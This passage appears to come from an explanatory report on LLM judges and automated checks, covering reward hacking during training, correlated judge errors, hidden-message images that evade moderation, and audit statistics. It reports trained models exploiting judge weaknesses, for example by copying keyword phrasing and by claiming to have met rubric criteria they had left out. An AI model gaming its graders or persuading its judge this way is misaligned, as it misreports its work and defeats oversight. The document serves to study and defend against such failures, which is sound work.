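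Other studies have found that judges fall short. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that the usual comparison favors the machine. Researchers typically measure how well the judge agrees with the median of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well individuals agree with each other. The median is steadier than any one person's rating, so it is easier to match. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others.

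By this measure, the best judges from three earlier studies did worse than people at rating code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of code. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those judges. Some judges had seemed better than people on the items people disagreed about most, but people will always look inconsistent on items chosen because they disagreed about them. On the code summaries, a person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

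*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) made a similarly matched comparison with 42 LLM judges in eight Indian languages. On subjective qualities, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level of agreement among people. Most of this gap disappeared on the one question with a verifiable answer. The recent results are consistent with judges being close to people when they apply an explicit rule and further away when they rate quality. However, the studies also differed in language and method of comparison, so the kind of question may not fully explain the results.

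### Agreement after optimization

These studies mostly measured agreement on outputs that nobody had selected for scoring well with the judge. In the invented example, the check agrees with people on 95% of outputs before optimization and 54.5% afterwards, so agreement measured before optimization would poorly predict agreement afterwards.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's errors changed during training. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question, and the reward depended on how many criteria it marked as met. On medical answers from an untrained model, the judge's verdicts on individual criteria matched the majority verdict of three stronger models 82.9% of the time.

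The researchers then trained the model against this judge. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end of training. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. A common mistake was to give full credit when only half of a criterion was met. For example, if a criterion required a drug and its dose, the judge might accept an answer that named only the drug.

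A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, held up well in the same experiment. Before training, it agreed with the stronger models on about 92% of criteria. When it supplied the reward, the stronger models rejected 15–21% of the new credits on medical questions, and this share showed no upward trend. Training against a judge therefore doesn't always make its errors more common. The reference for errors was a panel of models, though its agreement with human graders was within the range of agreement between people.

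Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. With the stronger judge, models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models judging without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points but became less accurate and less concise.

Optimization can also teach a generator to persuade the judge directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model increasingly wrote that its answers met the criteria, even when it left out the requested derivation or explanation. The original judge gave the trained model's answers an average score of 0.83, while a second judge, which had to quote supporting text, gave them 0.42. The second judge's stricter instructions might have lowered the scores of ordinary answers too, so training may not explain the whole difference.

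*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a search that discovered a judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, though nothing in its history had pointed to this. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the outputs copied the right phrasing, not because they became more precise. The researchers tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions, but concluded after six rounds of testing against 54 expert-labeled code repositories that this had failed.

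### Do different judges make different mistakes?

A second judge helps only when it catches bad outputs that the first one passes. If each judge passes 5% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, 0.25% of bad outputs pass both. If they always make the same errors, 5% do.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. They had judges choose the better of two responses and counted a choice as an error if it differed from a trusted label. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculated:

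effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models made errors with a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

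The effect on the earlier example can be large. Suppose two judges each pass 5% of bad outputs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The share of bad outputs that pass both is:

0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9%

If the same correlation applies to good outputs, 78% of the outputs that both judges accept are good. That is better than the 68% with one judge, but far below the 98% expected if the judges were independent. The correlation could be different for pass-or-fail verdicts than for choices between responses.

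Wrong labels could also inflate the correlation, because accurate judges would all appear to make errors on the same items. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely affected the correlation among the ten small judges. Mislabeled items could matter more for the frontier judges, which disagreed with fewer than one label in ten.

Using a second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer, and when they are more accurate. But in the newer experiment, the correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

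A second checker can repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language models. Language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence.

The correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was much lower, at 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the combined group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding judges that make different errors may not improve the verdict if they also make many more errors.

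In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried several judges as a training reward. A plain average of their scores worked no better than the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident verdicts and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than any single judge. That method can catch an error only if at least one judge doesn't share it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared view rather than toward people's.

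### Images with a hidden message

Moderation software classifies some pictures as harmless although people can see a hateful word or symbol in them. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six image classifiers and nine vision-language models on 1,571 AI-generated illusions of this kind. The classifiers included commercial ones from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| System | Hidden words detected | Hidden symbols detected |
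|---|---|---|
| Best classifier (Q16) | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Best vision-language model (LLaVA-Next) | 10.2% | 9.0% |

Even if these two systems never flagged the same image, together they would catch only about a third of the illusions. When the same words and symbols appeared openly, Q16 flagged 70% of the words and 85% of the symbols, and GPT-4o flagged all of both, so an inability to interpret the messages wasn't the main problem. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

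Whether people saw the message also depended on how they viewed the image. Three annotators who knew what to look for noticed it immediately in 1,031 images. In the other 540, about a third of the total, they saw it only under different viewing conditions. A human reviewer who glanced at each image could therefore miss many of the messages too.

Qu and colleagues then trained a detector on human-labeled illusions. It classified 93.8% of test images correctly, so the images contained enough information for detection, even though the other systems had failed. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and half were hateful. The reported results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless illusions. If only 1% of the illusions on a website were hateful, just 12% of the illusions it flagged would be hateful.

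### What each safeguard can detect

A held-out check, which takes no part in training, can reveal when the generator starts exploiting the check used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to a separate set of medical questions every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Greater strictness could explain why the held-out judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's were still rising.

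The held-out judge cost about 20 times as much per word fragment, so the researchers used it only occasionally. It can't detect errors that both it and the training judge make. It also becomes less informative if developers use it to choose among many versions of the generator, because picking the highest scorers favors versions it overrates, as best-of-n does with outputs.

Changing the check during training makes tricks for passing it less reliable, because they earn a reward only some of the time. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of each rubric's criteria at every training step. On science questions, the average held-out score late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% when they always used the full rubric. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. On medical questions the gain was only about two points, and the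 smallest model tested didn't improve.

Rotation detects nothing, so developers still need a separate check to tell whether it has worked. It also can't help with a weakness that affects every criterion. For example, a judge that accepts false claims in an answer could wrongly give the answer credit under whichever criteria it uses.

**Judges trained on defects that people have marked** can find problems that general-purpose judges miss, such as the malformed letters in TextPecker's training data and the hidden messages. They are less reliable on new kinds of defect. TextPecker, for example, did worse on images from a generator that wasn't in its training data.

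Developers can keep training the judge on new examples, but people need to find and label them. Otherwise the judge learns only from mistakes that some machine can already detect. Wang and colleagues warn that when a generator and a judge adapt to each other, they can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

People can inspect a random sample of the outputs that a check has accepted. This is the most direct way to estimate the false-acceptance rate, because it requires no assumptions about how the check works or what defects to expect.

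Suppose auditors inspect 300 accepted outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If auditors check a random sample of 300 accepted outputs and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. For a service that accepts a million outputs a day, even a rate just below 1% could mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

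The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they miss a third, as annotators initially did with the hidden messages, the limit after 300 clean audits is about 1.5%. Hurried raters can miss an even larger share of the mistakes in programs and mathematical solutions, so auditing this work may require more time or an independent way to verify the answer.

A low average failure rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 1% of accepted posts are in a particular language and half of those break the rules. These violations make up only 0.5% of all accepted posts, so 300 random audits would have a 22% chance of finding none of them. A company could sample each language separately to find them. If it is also worried about removing harmless posts, as Meta's employees were, it has to audit rejected posts too.

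The 1% limit applies only to the mix of outputs from which the auditors drew their sample. Retraining the generator changes that mix, so the limit no longer holds, even if the check and the auditors stay the same. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are good, and the check passes 95% of the good outputs and 0.5% of the bad ones. About 0.5% of accepted outputs are then bad. If retraining raises the pass rate of bad outputs to 50% and changes nothing else, about 34% of accepted outputs will be bad.

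A new audit would quickly catch a change that large, since ten random outputs would have more than a 98% chance of including a failure. Small changes take many more audits to detect. The same problem can arise without retraining if users learn which posts get past a moderation system and write more of them, so a platform has to keep sampling even when its software stays the same.

Developers can also weaken an audit by repeating it until they get the result they want. A generator with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing an audit that requires no failures in 300 outputs. If the developers retrain it 20 times without reducing that rate and run a new audit each time, there is a 63% chance that at least one version will pass. The audit then becomes another check the developers optimize against, so they would need a fresh sample from the version they chose to estimate its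 failure rate.
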